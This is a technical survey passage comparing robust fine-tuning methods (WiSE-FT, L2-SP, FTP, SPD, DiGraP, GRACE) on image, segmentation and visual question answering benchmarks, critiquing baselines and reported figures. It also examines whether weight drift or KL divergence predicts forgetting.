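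Huang and colleagues also used these two benchmarks to order the modules, deciding which parts to protect after looking at success under changed conditions. The results therefore aren't a clean test of a choice made without OOD data. Tests on a real robot arm and on CALVIN, another simulated benchmark, are better. On CALVIN, the average number of tasks completed in a sequence of five rose by 0.7 for MiniVLA-OFT and by 0.1 for OpenVLA-OFT.

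For the robot arm, they trained MiniVLA-OFT on 600 demonstrations of four tasks, such as stacking cups, and then changed the objects. Success on the original tasks rose from 40% to 72.5%. With the changed objects, the published averages rose from 22.5% to 52.5%, but the four baseline scores average 25%, so the gain is 27.5 points instead of 30. These numbers are rough because each task had only ten attempts, but the improvement is large.

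Huang and colleagues also compared schedules on LIBERO. A constant strength of 0.5 gave 80% success on the training tasks and 1.5% under changed conditions, while a linear schedule starting from 0.5 gave 88% and 4.75%. The linear schedule's lower average strength could explain part of the difference, but a linear schedule starting from 2, which averages twice the constant strength, also beat the constant one, with 84% and 3%. This suggests that where the restraint acts matters as well as its average strength.

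### Interpolating after training

WiSE-FT sets the balance after training. Each value of α in its average, (1 − α)θ0 + αθ1, gives a model on the straight line from the pre-trained weights θ0 to the fine-tuned weights θ1, so a single training run provides a range of compromises between task loss and distance. Trying eleven values of α requires averaging the two sets of weights and running the tests eleven times, whereas trying eleven values of λ in L2-SP would require eleven training runs. The final model has one set of weights, so it is no slower than the original.

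Wortsman and colleagues tested WiSE-FT on a large CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet. Their five shifted datasets were the four ImageNet variants described earlier and ObjectNet, which contains photographs of objects in varied scenes.

| | ImageNet | Average of five shifted datasets | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 76.6 | 73.4 | 77.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 86.2 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 | 86.8 | 76.9 | 79.9 |

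The averaged model was better than both models that went into it on ImageNet and on the shifted data. On six other distribution shifts, including satellite images and wildlife photographs, α = 0.5 raised accuracy by 1.7 to 23.2 points over ordinary fine-tuning and lowered accuracy on the original distribution by at most 0.3 points.

#### Why a point off the front can be robust

In the two-weight example, interpolation is a poor compromise. At a drift of 0.914, its task loss is 0.633, compared with 0.083 on the Pareto front. Interpolation shrinks the change in every weight by the same fraction, including the changes that reduce the task loss most.

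Yet when Wortsman and colleagues varied the strength of a squared-distance penalty, along with the learning rate and other settings, none of the resulting models matched the best WiSE-FT curve for accuracy on ImageNet and under shift. The only other method that matched it also averaged weights, using the whole training run. The front describes only task loss and drift, so a point on it need not have the best OOD accuracy. If the OOD loss in the two-weight example is ½[(θ₁ − 0.5)² + (θ₂ − 0.5)²], it is 0.021 at the interpolated point and 0.167 at the point on the front with the same drift. A different OOD loss could reverse the order.

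When fine-tuning changes only the last linear layer, there is a more specific explanation for why averaging the weights can help. Averaging the weights is then the same as averaging the two models' class scores, so the more confident model has more influence on the result. Suppose that for a sketch of a lemon, the pre-trained model scores "lemon" 5 and "tennis ball" 2, while the fine-tuned model scores them 1 and 2. The averages are 3 and 2. For an ordinary photograph of a lemon, the pre-trained model might give 2 and 2.5 and the fine-tuned model 6 and 1, which average to 4 and 1.75. The averaged model classifies both images correctly, although each model alone gets one wrong.

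Wortsman and colleagues found this pattern in real models. The two models made different mistakes. The pre-trained one was more confident on shifted data, while the fine-tuned one was more confident on ImageNet. When they disagreed, the average's prediction matched the pre-trained model's more often on most of the shifted datasets.

If fine-tuning changes every layer, averaging weights is no longer the same as averaging outputs. Averaging the weights of two networks trained from different random starts usually gives a model no better than guessing. Averaging worked for CLIP because accuracy stayed high at every point on the line between the pre-trained and fine-tuned weights. On ImageNet and all five shifted datasets, accuracy at each α was at least as high as the corresponding weighted average of the two endpoint accuracies. Wortsman and colleagues relate this to earlier findings about networks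 that share part of their training, but they do not establish the reason.

#### Choosing α

WiSE-FT reduces the compute needed for the search, but it still requires choosing a point on the curve. Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 when nothing is known about future data, because it was close to the best value in most of their experiments. They also report scores for the best α, but they chose it separately for each column of results using the test data, so those scores are upper limits. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) uses ID validation accuracy to choose between 0, 0.5 and 1 for one medical dataset, but the α with the best ID accuracy may not be the most robust. The cautious rule is to choose the smallest α whose ID accuracy is close to the best, which takes little compute with WiSE-FT.

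WiSE-FT needs a pre-trained model that can already do the task, or at least an output layer to put at the θ0 end of the line. For models without such a layer, the same benchmark interpolated between a linear probe and the LP-FT model trained from it. In principle, WiSE-FT can follow any fine-tuning method, but the line between the two models has to stay in a region of low loss. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) suggests that its own training method may move the weights out of the region that contains the pre-trained model and most ordinary fine-tuned ones. As an alternative to averaging, it trains the new model to imitate the outputs of a WiSE-FT model.

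## What the benchmark comparisons show

TPGM, FTP, SPD and DiGraP all had higher average OOD scores than ordinary fine-tuning in the papers that introduced them. The gains range from less than half a point to 16 points, depending on the model and the task. The gaps between the methods are usually much smaller. All scores below are percentages.

### DomainNet with a ResNet-50

In one standard comparison, researchers take a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet without labels, fine-tune it on DomainNet's photographs, and test it on sketches, paintings, infographics and clipart.

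| Method | Photographs (ID) | Average of the other four domains (OOD) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 73.0 | 26.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 82.0 | 34.5 |
| L2-SP | 81.5 | 36.2 |
| MARS-SP | 81.9 | 36.5 |
| LP-FT | 82.9 | 36.8 |
| TPGM | 82.7 | 36.9 |
| FTP | 82.2 | 37.6 |
| DiGraP | 82.2 | 38.0 |

Huang and colleagues ran DiGraP themselves and copied the other rows from the FTP paper by Tian and colleagues. Tian and colleagues had copied the scores for the older methods from their own TPGM paper.

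DiGraP gained 3.5 points out of distribution over ordinary fine-tuning, with no loss in distribution. It leads FTP by 0.4 points on average, with leads of 0.2 on both sketches and paintings, 0.5 on clipart and 0.7 on infographics. FTP's published spread is at most 0.1 points in each domain, so the lead may be real, but Huang and colleagues give no spread for DiGraP. MARS-SP has a spread of 1.3 to 2.5 points, so its rank in the table is unreliable.

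Two methods can also differ in OOD accuracy because they trade it against ID accuracy differently. LP-FT was 0.7 points better than DiGraP on photographs (ID) and 1.2 points worse on the other domains (OOD). Huang and colleagues therefore ran a controlled version of LP-FT with stronger regularisation, which lowered its ID accuracy to 82.18%, close to DiGraP's 82.20%, and raised its OOD accuracy to 37.3%. That cut DiGraP's OOD lead to 0.7 points, and LP-FT was slightly ahead on clipart. FTP's ID accuracy was already 82.17%, so at about 82.2% ID, OOD accuracy was 37.3% for LP-FT, 37.6% for FTP and 38.0% for DiGraP. Huang and colleagues did not run a controlled version of L2-SP or TPGM.

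With CLIP's ResNet-50, FTP's gains were larger. It reached 84.2% ID and 39.9% OOD, compared with 80.9% and 34.2% for ordinary fine-tuning. TPGM was close behind FTP, with 83.6% and 39.7%. FTP's lead over ordinary fine-tuning grew when Tian and colleagues used only a tenth of the photographs. Ordinary fine-tuning then reached 57.4% ID and 19.1% OOD, while FTP reached 72.9% and 29.8%. Partial Fusion, a much simpler method that trains little more than the parameters of the normalisation layers, did about as well as FTP, with 71.0% and 30.0%. When data are scarce, reducing the number of trainable weights can apparently help as much as learning a separate limit for each layer.

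### ImageNet with CLIP

Tian and colleagues tested SPD by fine-tuning CLIP's ViT-Base on ImageNet. The OOD column averages ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

| Method | ImageNet (ID) | Four variants (OOD) |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 67.7 | 48.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 83.7 | 46.0 |
| Linear probing | 78.3 | 48.8 |
| LP-FT | 83.0 | 46.6 |
| L2-SP | 83.4 | 46.1 |
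| FTP | 84.2 | 49.7 |
| SPD | 84.2 | 50.1 |
| WiSE-FT | 80.9 | 55.8 |
| FTP, then interpolation | 82.6 | 56.2 |
| SPD, then interpolation | 81.7 | 56.5 |

(The published averages are 47.0 for ordinary fine-tuning and 55.6 for WiSE-FT, but the individual scores give the values in the table.)

SPD improved on ordinary fine-tuning by 0.5 points in ID accuracy and 4.2 points in OOD accuracy. Interpolating the ordinary fine-tuned model with the original CLIP raised OOD accuracy by 9.8 points but lowered ID accuracy by 2.7. Interpolating the SPD model instead raised ID accuracy by 0.8 points and OOD accuracy by a further 0.7, so most of the combined method's OOD improvement comes from interpolation. Interpolating the FTP model gave 0.9 points more ID accuracy than interpolating the SPD model and 0.3 points less OOD accuracy, so neither is clearly better.

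The interpolated FTP and WiSE-FT scores are somewhat optimistic because they were selected using the OOD test data. In the FTP paper, Tian and colleagues tried nine mixing fractions and reported the model with the best average over ImageNet and its variants. SPD's strength was instead chosen using ID validation accuracy.

SPD's average is higher than the original CLIP's only because of its gains on two of the four variants. SPD gained 13.4 points on ImageNet-V2 and 5.7 on sketches, but lost 5.2 on ImageNet-A and 7.7 on ImageNet-R. WiSE-FT was better than the original model on all four.

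### Segmentation and sentiment

The largest gains are on PASCAL-Context, an image segmentation dataset. The score is the mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the total area they cover, averaged over classes. The model combines a pre-trained image encoder, Swin-Tiny, with a randomly initialized decoder. The OOD tests use the same images with added fog, blur, noise or changed brightness.

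| Method | Clean images (ID) | Corrupted images (OOD) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 | 44.0 |
| Smaller learning rates in lower layers | 72.1 | 54.5 |
| L2-SP | 73.5 | 56.7 |
| TPGM | 72.6 | 57.0 |
| FTP | 73.8 | 58.4 |
| SPD | 74.3 | 60.1 |

SPD has the best scores, though more than half of its lead over FTP comes from Gaussian noise. The table shows no trade-off between ID and OOD accuracy, since every method beats ordinary fine-tuning by at least 6 points on clean images. All methods used the same base learning rate, and lowering it in the earlier layers was enough to achieve 10.5 points of SPD's 16.1-point gain on corrupted images. The rate was probably too high for the pre-trained encoder. On a related task, estimating the orientation of surfaces, smaller learning rates in the lower layers gave an average error of 20.54 on corrupted images, compared with 20.48 for FTP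 and 23.48 for ordinary fine-tuning.

The gains on language tasks are tiny. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned T5 to judge the sentiment of Amazon reviews and tested it on three other sentiment datasets from BOSS, a collection of OOD language tests. Average OOD accuracy was 53.5% for DiGraP, 53.1% for both ordinary fine-tuning and FTP, and 52.4% for L2-SP. DiGraP's ID accuracy was 0.03 points higher than that of ordinary fine-tuning.

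### Visual question answering with PaliGemma

In visual question answering, the model receives an image and a question and writes a short answer. Ten people have answered each question, and the model's answer gets full marks if it matches at least three of theirs. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned PaliGemma on VQAv2 with LoRA and tested it on nine other datasets.

Six of these are near variants of VQAv2, with edited images, reworded questions, altered patterns of answers, or questions people chose because they mislead models. The other three come from different sources. TextVQA requires reading text in the image, VizWiz has photographs taken by users, often of poor quality, and OK-VQA requires outside knowledge.

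| Method | VQAv2 (ID) | Six near datasets | Three far datasets | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 54.4 | 45.7 | 20.1 | 37.2 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 86.3 | 75.1 | 37.8 | 62.6 |
| LP-FT | 86.0 | 73.4 | 31.2 | 59.3 |
| WiSE-FT | 71.4 | 63.3 | 33.9 | 53.5 |
| FTP | 81.8 | 72.3 | 42.0 | 62.2 |
| DiGraP | 87.4 | 75.9 | 38.8 | 63.5 |
| SPD | 87.4 | 75.9 | 38.9 | 63.6 |

The SPD scores come from the paper by Tian and colleagues.

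Ordinary fine-tuning improved accuracy on all nine OOD datasets, so there was no overall loss of robustness to prevent. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because fine-tuning kept the model's structure and its pre-training loss, whereas image classification usually replaces both. Learning the expected answer format probably also helped. When Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with LLaVA-7B, another model that answers questions about images, its VQAv2 score rose from 3.3% to 72.5% after training on a tenth of the data. The initial score was more likely due to answers in a form that the scoring rule rejected than to poor vision.

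WiSE-FT scored 9 points below ordinary fine-tuning across the nine datasets. With such a large gap between the original and fine-tuned models, mixing in the original weights mainly removed what the model had learned. But at α = 1, WiSE-FT is the fine-tuned model, so choosing α by ID accuracy, as Huang and colleagues chose the strength of DiGraP, would have given a model at least as good on VQAv2 as ordinary fine-tuning. The 71.4% therefore reflects one poor mixture, and tuning α would have avoided most of the damage.

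FTP lost 4.5 points on VQAv2 but had the best scores on all three far datasets. On TextVQA it reached 49.1%, compared with 42.1% for ordinary fine-tuning and 44.1% for DiGraP. Huang and colleagues were already using FTP's weakest setting, κ = 0, so they could not relax it further. They do not explain the gains on the far datasets, which do not obviously follow from staying close to the original model, since that model scored only 14.9% on TextVQA. Stopping an ordinary fine-tuning run at 81.8% ID accuracy would test whether less training has the same effect.

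The ranking also depends on how we average. There are twice as many near datasets as far ones, so a simple average over all datasets gives the near group twice the weight, and FTP finishes 0.5 points behind ordinary fine-tuning. If we weight the two groups equally, FTP finishes 0.7 points ahead.

Some of the near datasets are hardly OOD for this model. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 94.4% on one set of edited images, higher than on VQAv2. Huang and colleagues measured how far each dataset's features lie from those of the training data. The combined distance for images and questions was 34.81 for both VQA-CP, the dataset with altered answer patterns, and the VQAv2 validation set.

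The results were similar when Huang and colleagues turned DomainNet into a question-answering task. They asked "What is in the image?" and matched each answer to the closest of the 345 class names.

| PaliGemma on DomainNet | Photographs (ID) | Other five domains (OOD) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 92.6 | 59.6 |
| LP-FT | 92.6 | 59.8 |
| WiSE-FT | 80.6 | 52.9 |
| FTP | 87.5 | 58.6 |
| DiGraP | 92.7 | 61.2 |

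With LLaVA, DiGraP's OOD advantage over ordinary fine-tuning shrank to 0.5 points on this task and 0.6 on visual question answering. FTP with LLaVA scored 43.4% OOD on DomainNet, below the 44.3% the model scored before fine-tuning.

### SPD against DiGraP

Huang and colleagues leave SPD out of the accuracy tables in the DiGraP paper, although the three people who wrote the SPD paper also worked on DiGraP. The DiGraP appendix does include an SPD model in its feature analysis. Across the two papers' results, SPD averages 63.55% on the nine visual question answering datasets and DiGraP averages 63.50%. SPD is ahead on six datasets and DiGraP on three, and they differ by 0.01 percentage points on VQAv2.

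The papers give different batch sizes, 16 for SPD and 128 for DiGraP. Both teams used eight GPUs, so the SPD figure may be the number of examples per GPU, which would make its total 128 as well. The scores for ordinary fine-tuning, linear probing, LP-FT and WiSE-FT are also identical in the two papers, which suggests a shared set-up. Even if the set-ups match, an average difference of 0.05 points between single runs can't establish that either method is better.

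The two methods look less alike on image classification. Both teams fine-tuned a CLIP ViT-Base on DomainNet's photographs. Averaged over sketches, paintings, infographics and clipart, the results were:

| | Ordinary fine-tuning, ID and OOD | New method, ID and OOD | OOD gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPD paper | 84.8 and 47.0 | 87.1 and 54.5 | 7.5 |
| DiGraP paper | 86.5 and 49.8 | 86.2 and 51.3 | 1.4 |

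SPD improved accuracy in all four domains. DiGraP gained 5.4 points on sketches and 2.7 on clipart but lost 1.6 on paintings and 0.8 on infographics. The reported scores for ordinary fine-tuning differ, so the training recipes must have differed too, and some of SPD's larger gain may reflect a weaker baseline. But SPD's final accuracy was also 3.2 points higher than DiGraP's. Calling DiGraP the better method would require a direct comparison with SPD on this task.

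SPD's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning didn't depend on fine-tuning with photographs. Tian and colleagues fine-tuned on each of DomainNet's six domains in turn, and SPD's average OOD accuracy was 4.1 to 11.6 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning's. (The published average for paintings is 36.92%, but the individual scores average 39.62%, so two digits were probably swapped.) SPD's ID accuracy was also higher for five domains, but 1.9 points lower for Quickdraw.

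### How strong the baselines are

Huang and colleagues give ordinary fine-tuning and L2-SP a single row in their PaliGemma tables, reasoning that AdamW's weight decay already pulls LoRA's added weights towards zero. But that decay was only 0.0001 and shrank LoRA's matrices by at most one part in ten million per step.

The full DomainNet training set has 111,307 photographs. Ten passes in batches of 128 take about 8,700 steps, over which the decay shrinks each matrix by less than 0.09% and their product by less than 0.18%. If the true batch size were 16, each matrix would still shrink by less than 0.7%. Shrinking each matrix by 10% in 8,700 steps would take a weight decay of about 0.012, 120 times the value used. The decay is therefore too weak for these tables to include a real L2-SP baseline.

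The full fine-tuning experiments include separate runs for L2-SP. The table below shows how much of the best method's OOD gain L2-SP achieved, excluding interpolation.

| Experiment | Ordinary fine-tuning | L2-SP | Best method | Share of gain from L2-SP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 without labels, DomainNet | 34.5 | 36.2 | 38.0 (DiGraP) | 50% |
| CLIP ResNet-50, DomainNet | 34.2 | 38.3 | 39.9 (FTP) | 71% |
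| Swin-Tiny, PASCAL-Context | 44.0 | 56.7 | 60.1 (SPD) | 79% |
| CLIP ViT-Base, ImageNet | 46.0 | 46.1 | 50.1 (SPD) | 3% |
| CLIP ViT-Base, DomainNet | 49.8 | 49.9 | 51.3 (DiGraP) | 7% |

In the first three experiments, the old penalty achieved at least half of the improvement. In the last two, it hardly differed from ordinary fine-tuning. The ImageNet run used λ = 0.00001, a value that barely reduced drift in the clipart sweep, so the penalty was probably too weak to matter. A stronger penalty might not have helped, though, since no value in that sweep raised OOD accuracy by more than half a point.

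A continual-learning experiment in the FTP paper also suggests that a simple penalty can be competitive. Tian and colleagues split ImageNet-R into ten tasks and trained a model on them one after another, using three random seeds. FTP and an L2 penalty on weight changes both reached 76.06% accuracy over all tasks. The penalty led to less forgetting, with a score of 1.68 against 2.27 for FTP. Adding elastic weight consolidation to FTP raised accuracy to 77.26% and cut forgetting to 1.48.

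#### Copied scores and missing repeats

Many baseline scores appear in several papers but come from a single set of experiments. Tian and colleagues reused the ImageNet and PASCAL-Context baselines from the FTP paper, including the two incorrect ImageNet averages. Reusing scores saves computation, but any weakness in the original baseline carries over to later comparisons that use it.

Copying can also introduce errors. For LLaMA-13B with LoRA, the SPD paper reports a score of 80.5% for ordinary fine-tuning on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, compared with 92.0% for SPD. With that 80.5%, the eight baseline scores should average 79.2%, but the published average is 80.5%, which fits a HellaSwag score of about 90.5%. If that is the correct score, SPD gained about 1.5 points on this test, not 11.5.

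The FTP paper gives spreads for its DomainNet and PASCAL-Context results but states the number of runs only for its continual-learning test. The SPD and DiGraP papers give single scores. DiGraP's runs with different values of μ partly make up for this, because all fifteen, across PaliGemma and CLIP, had OOD accuracy 0.1 to 1.6 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning. DiGraP's advantage is therefore unlikely to come from one lucky run, although a single unlucky baseline run in each experiment could still exaggerate it.

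### GRACE and adversarial robustness

In *The Geometry of Robustness*, Chopra, Halbe and colleagues (2026) aim for adversarial robustness as well as ID and OOD accuracy. Adversarial robustness is accuracy on images that an attacker has changed slightly to cause mistakes. In their tests, the attacker can change each pixel value by at most 4/255 of its range.

The GRACE method trains CLIP with LoRA and adds two terms to the task loss. The first trains the model to classify attacked images correctly even after small weight changes chosen to raise the loss, and it allows more complex changes in layers where the loss curves more sharply. The second takes three feature vectors for the same image, from the clean version, the attacked version and the model with changed weights, and penalises the volume of the box they span. This volume is zero when the vectors are identical, but also whenever they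 lie in the same plane, even if they point in very different directions, so a low penalty doesn't guarantee similar features.

The results below are for CLIP ViT-B/32 fine-tuned on ImageNet. PMG-AFT is an earlier method that trains on attacked images while keeping the model close to its pre-trained version.

| Method | ImageNet (ID) | V2, Sketch and R (OOD) | Eight other datasets | Natural adversarial images | ImageNet under attack |
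|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 63.4 | 55.6 | 59.3 | 35.3 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 74.9 | 56.0 | 57.2 | 25.8 | 0.0 |
| WiSE-FT | 70.2 | 56.1 | 60.4 | 36.2 | 0.0 |
| TPGM | 74.1 | 56.9 | 58.2 | 35.6 | 0.0 |
| SPD | 73.7 | 56.6 | 58.0 | 34.8 | 0.0 |
| PMG-AFT | 58.2 | 41.6 | 45.2 | 10.6 | 26.8 |
| GRACE | 74.2 | 54.4 | 59.6 | 22.7 | 25.4 |

Staying near the pre-trained weights doesn't protect against these attacks, because the original CLIP isn't robust to them. GRACE improved on earlier adversarial training. It reached 25.4% accuracy under attack and kept nearly all of the ID accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning, whereas PMG-AFT lost more than 16 points of ID accuracy.

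GRACE's OOD result is weaker than it appears from the summary figures. Chopra and colleagues report an average OOD accuracy of 57.0% for GRACE, slightly above the 56.6% for ordinary fine-tuning. Half of that average comes from eight datasets of cars, flowers, satellite images and other subjects, which measure retention more than OOD accuracy on the ImageNet task. On the three ImageNet shifts alone, GRACE scored 1.6 points below ordinary fine-tuning. It scored 12.6 points below the original CLIP on natural adversarial images, which are unaltered but difficult photographs from ImageNet-A and a similar set. The 10.8-point ID gain in the abstract is relative to CLIP before fine-tuning.

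Much of GRACE's lead over earlier adversarial methods also disappears when those methods train only a small number of added parameters, as GRACE does. Trained this way, PMG-AFT scored 70.0% on ID data, 52.0% on the combined OOD average, and 22.7% on the adversarial average, where GRACE scored slightly lower at 22.4%.

The GRACE experiments, by a group that again includes Kira, later tested SPD and TPGM too. TPGM, the older method, did slightly better than SPD on both ImageNet and the three ImageNet shifts, with both versions of CLIP, whereas SPD had done better on PASCAL-Context. With ViT-B/16, the version of CLIP that divides each image into smaller patches, accuracy on the shifts was 60.4% for ordinary fine-tuning, 64.9% for SPD, 65.5% for TPGM and 66.6% for WiSE-FT, and all three methods also beat ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet.

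Kira is an author of the FTP, SPD, DiGraP and GRACE papers, so even their comparisons of one another's methods are not independent tests.

*FRAMES-VQA* (2025) is a benchmark for comparing robust fine-tuning methods on questions about images. It sorts changes in the data by whether they affect images, questions or both, and measures how large they are. Fine-tuning increased the influence of changed questions on the model's combined representation of image and question. With more robust methods, shifts in the image or question alone correlated less with shifts in the combined representation. In the DiGraP appendix, however, ordinary fine-tuning and SPD had the lowest correlations for questions, although SPD was more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning on eight of the nine OOD datasets.

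## Does distance in weights predict lost robustness?

Limiting weight drift protects OOD accuracy only if drift is a good predictor of the damage from fine-tuning. Tian and colleagues tested this in 2024 by fine-tuning CLIP's ViT-Base on DomainNet's clipart images with eleven strengths of L2-SP, with eleven strengths of SPD, and with neither. They measured final drift, ID accuracy on clipart, and average OOD accuracy on photographs, paintings, sketches and Quickdraw.

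| Method and λ | Drift | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restraint | 0.59 | 79.9 | 41.3 |
| L2-SP, 0.0003 | 0.46 | 79.3 | 40.5 |
| L2-SP, 0.001 | 0.34 | 78.9 | 41.1 |
| L2-SP, 0.01 | 0.14 | 69.7 | 37.2 |
| L2-SP, 0.1 | 0.03 | 27.3 | 14.9 |
| SPD, 0.7 | 0.44 | 80.0 | 42.7 |
| SPD, 1.5 | 0.34 | 80.7 | 45.3 |
| SPD, 2.1 | 0.31 | 81.2 | 45.7 |

In the SPD sweep, the correlation between drift and OOD accuracy was −0.96, so models that stayed closer to θ0 were more robust. In the L2-SP sweep, the correlation was positive, at +0.66 over all runs and +0.74 without the strongest penalty. Reducing drift from 0.59 to 0.34 with L2-SP left OOD accuracy near 41%, and stronger penalties lowered both ID and OOD accuracy.

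The 14.9% at a drift of 0.03 probably occurs because the output layer started without useful values and never learned the task. A loss of pre-trained ability is unlikely, since the features can hardly have changed. The strongest L2-SP penalties therefore show underfitting, and the flat stretch between drifts of 0.34 and 0.59 is more informative.

At a drift of 0.34, SPD was 4.1 points better than L2-SP out of distribution (OOD) and 1.8 points better in distribution. Switching methods at a fixed drift therefore changed OOD accuracy almost as much as varying SPD's strength across its whole range (4.4 points). Each result comes from a single run, but the next stronger and next weaker settings in each sweep gave OOD accuracies within 0.7 points of it.

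Drift predicts OOD accuracy well across SPD runs that differ only in λ (correlation −0.96). This doesn't show that reducing drift by other means would improve OOD accuracy, because λ also affects which layers move and when. ID accuracy also rose slightly across the sweep, but that can't fully explain the OOD gains. With λ = 1.1, ID accuracy was the same as without restraint, while drift was 0.36 instead of 0.59 and OOD accuracy was 2.7 points higher.

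Tian and colleagues fine-tuned on each of the six domains in turn. L2-SP reduced the drift every time, but OOD accuracy fell by about 2 points after fine-tuning on photographs or paintings and rose by 0.1 to 1.5 points for the other four domains. For photographs, L2-SP cut the drift by more than half, from 1.53 to 0.70.

Drift predicts lost robustness even less well across different tasks. After ordinary fine-tuning on clipart, the model had a drift of 0.83 and classified 54.5% of photographs correctly. After fine-tuning on Quickdraw with SPD, its drift was only 0.58, but it classified 18.7% of photographs correctly.

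### Which weights moved

Total drift does not measure direction. Suppose that moving one weight by d raises the OOD loss by 2d², while moving another by d raises it by 0.005d². A drift of 0.34 raises the loss by 0.23 if only the first weight moves and by 0.0006 if only the second does. Two models that have each drifted by 0.34 in perpendicular directions are also 0.48 apart, further than either is from θ0.

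L2-SP pulls every layer towards θ0 at every step, while SPD pulls a layer only when the newest gradient points back towards θ0. At the same total drift, SPD may therefore let the layers that the task needs move further and the others move less. Tian and colleagues report only the total drift for these runs, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

Freezing selected weights gives more direct evidence. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, trained language models on Korean text and measured forgetting as the rise in loss on English and code. They concentrated on the output embeddings, the rows of the last layer that give each token (a word or piece of a word) its score. Freezing the output weights with the smallest typical gradients, which they link to tokens that are rare in the new text, removed 31% to 51% of the forgetting in five of six settings, with no loss of learning.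 Freezing the same number of weights in the body of the network removed only 0.4% to 12.3%. (In the sixth setting, the smallest model had collapsed at its usual learning rate.)

They trace this harmful drift to Adam. A token that never appears in the new text gets a tiny gradient at every step, always pushing its score down. Adam divides each gradient by its typical size plus a small constant ε, so a steady gradient of 10⁻⁷ moves the weight by about nine tenths of the learning rate with the default ε of 10⁻⁸, but by only a thousandth of the learning rate with an ε of 10⁻⁴. Raising ε for the output layer alone removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven of eight settings.

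Which weights need protection depends on the data. When Han and colleagues fine-tuned on English instructions, freezing the output layer reduced forgetting by at most 12%. Freezing the feed-forward layers reduced it by 28% to 45%, but also reduced learning by 4% to 15%.

Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, trained two language models on a card game in which the player combines four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the OOD test. After training, they reset either the singular vectors of each weight matrix (its main directions) or its singular values (how much it stretches along those directions) to those of an earlier, more robust checkpoint. Resetting the singular values changed almost nothing. Resetting the singular vectors in the first ten and last five layers recovered OOD accuracy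 in a LLaMA model but had little effect on a Qwen model. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) also reports that the outer layers mattered most for OOD accuracy.

Jin and colleagues conclude that the rotation of the singular vectors matters more than the change in the singular values. But the singular values had changed by no more than about 0.005, so resetting them barely moved the weights, while resetting the singular vectors probably undid much more of the drift. A fair comparison would undo the same amount of drift in both cases.

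### Weights against outputs in "RL's Razor"

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared many possible predictors of forgetting to find out why reinforcement learning (RL) causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. In RL, a model generates its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely, while supervised fine-tuning trains the model on given answers. They trained dozens of models with each method. A language model with 3 billion weights learned mathematics, science questions or tool use, and a robot-control model learned to pick up a can. At the same accuracy on the new task, the models trained with RL had forgotten less.

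Shenfeld and colleagues needed a much smaller network to test many predictors. They pre-trained a three-layer network on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it only to tell odd digits from even ones. Any even digit counted as correct for an even image, so many different models could score perfectly on the task. They measured forgetting as the drop in accuracy on clothing.

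Their best predictor was the KL divergence from the original model π₀ to the fine-tuned model π, averaged over inputs x from the new task:

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y|x) log [π₀(y|x) / π(y|x)],

where the sum runs over possible answers y. Suppose the original model gives an image a 50% chance of being a 2 and a 50% chance of being a 4. A fine-tuned model that keeps those odds has a divergence of 0 on this image, and one that changes them to 90% and 10% has a divergence of 0.51. Both always answer with an even digit.

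For each candidate, they fitted a quadratic curve and calculated R², the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for.

| Predictor | R² |
|---|---|
| KL from original to fine-tuned model | 0.96 |
| KL from fine-tuned to original model | 0.93 |
| Total variation between outputs | 0.80 |
| Euclidean distance between outputs | 0.56 |
| Weight change, Fisher-weighted | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
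| Weight change, sum of absolute values | 0.34 |
| Activation change, Euclidean | 0.55 |
| Activation change, sum of absolute values | 0.52 |

The list does not include plain Euclidean drift, the measure in the two-objective problem. The other weight measures predicted much worse than KL, though two of them still accounted for over half of the variation. The Fisher-weighted result is the strongest evidence against weight distance as a predictor, because that measure used inputs from the old task, while KL needed only the new task's data.

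Shenfeld and colleagues then changed KL deliberately. They calculated the labels that would give perfect accuracy with the smallest possible KL, and supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL did. This is better evidence than a correlation, but new labels change the whole course of training, including how the weights move, so the experiment doesn't isolate KL as the cause.

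These results measure retention across two different tasks, recognising clothing and sorting digits, so they don't show how well KL or drift would predict accuracy on the same task when the data shifts.

### Does the KL result hold elsewhere?

Shenfeld and colleagues found that KL predicted forgetting in their language models with an R² of 0.71, but other groups have found weaker relationships. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52 across two small language models, three tasks and three training methods. RL had the smallest KL and the least forgetting in all six combinations of model and task. Of the two supervised methods, however, the one with the larger KL caused less forgetting in four of the six.

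KL also didn't predict which runs would lose more when they were trained on different tasks. One Qwen model trained by RL on number puzzles had a KL of 34.9 and lost 0.9% on other tasks. The same model trained instead on its own correct answers to general-knowledge questions had a KL of 3.0 but lost 14%.

*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested the predictor on two language models with 7 and 8 billion weights. After training on invented news, KL correlated positively with lost ability in mathematics and in following instructions (0.22 to 0.54). After training on biomedical documents, three of the four correlations were negative. Each correlation comes from only six runs, and with six runs a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so these results neither confirm nor refute the predictor.

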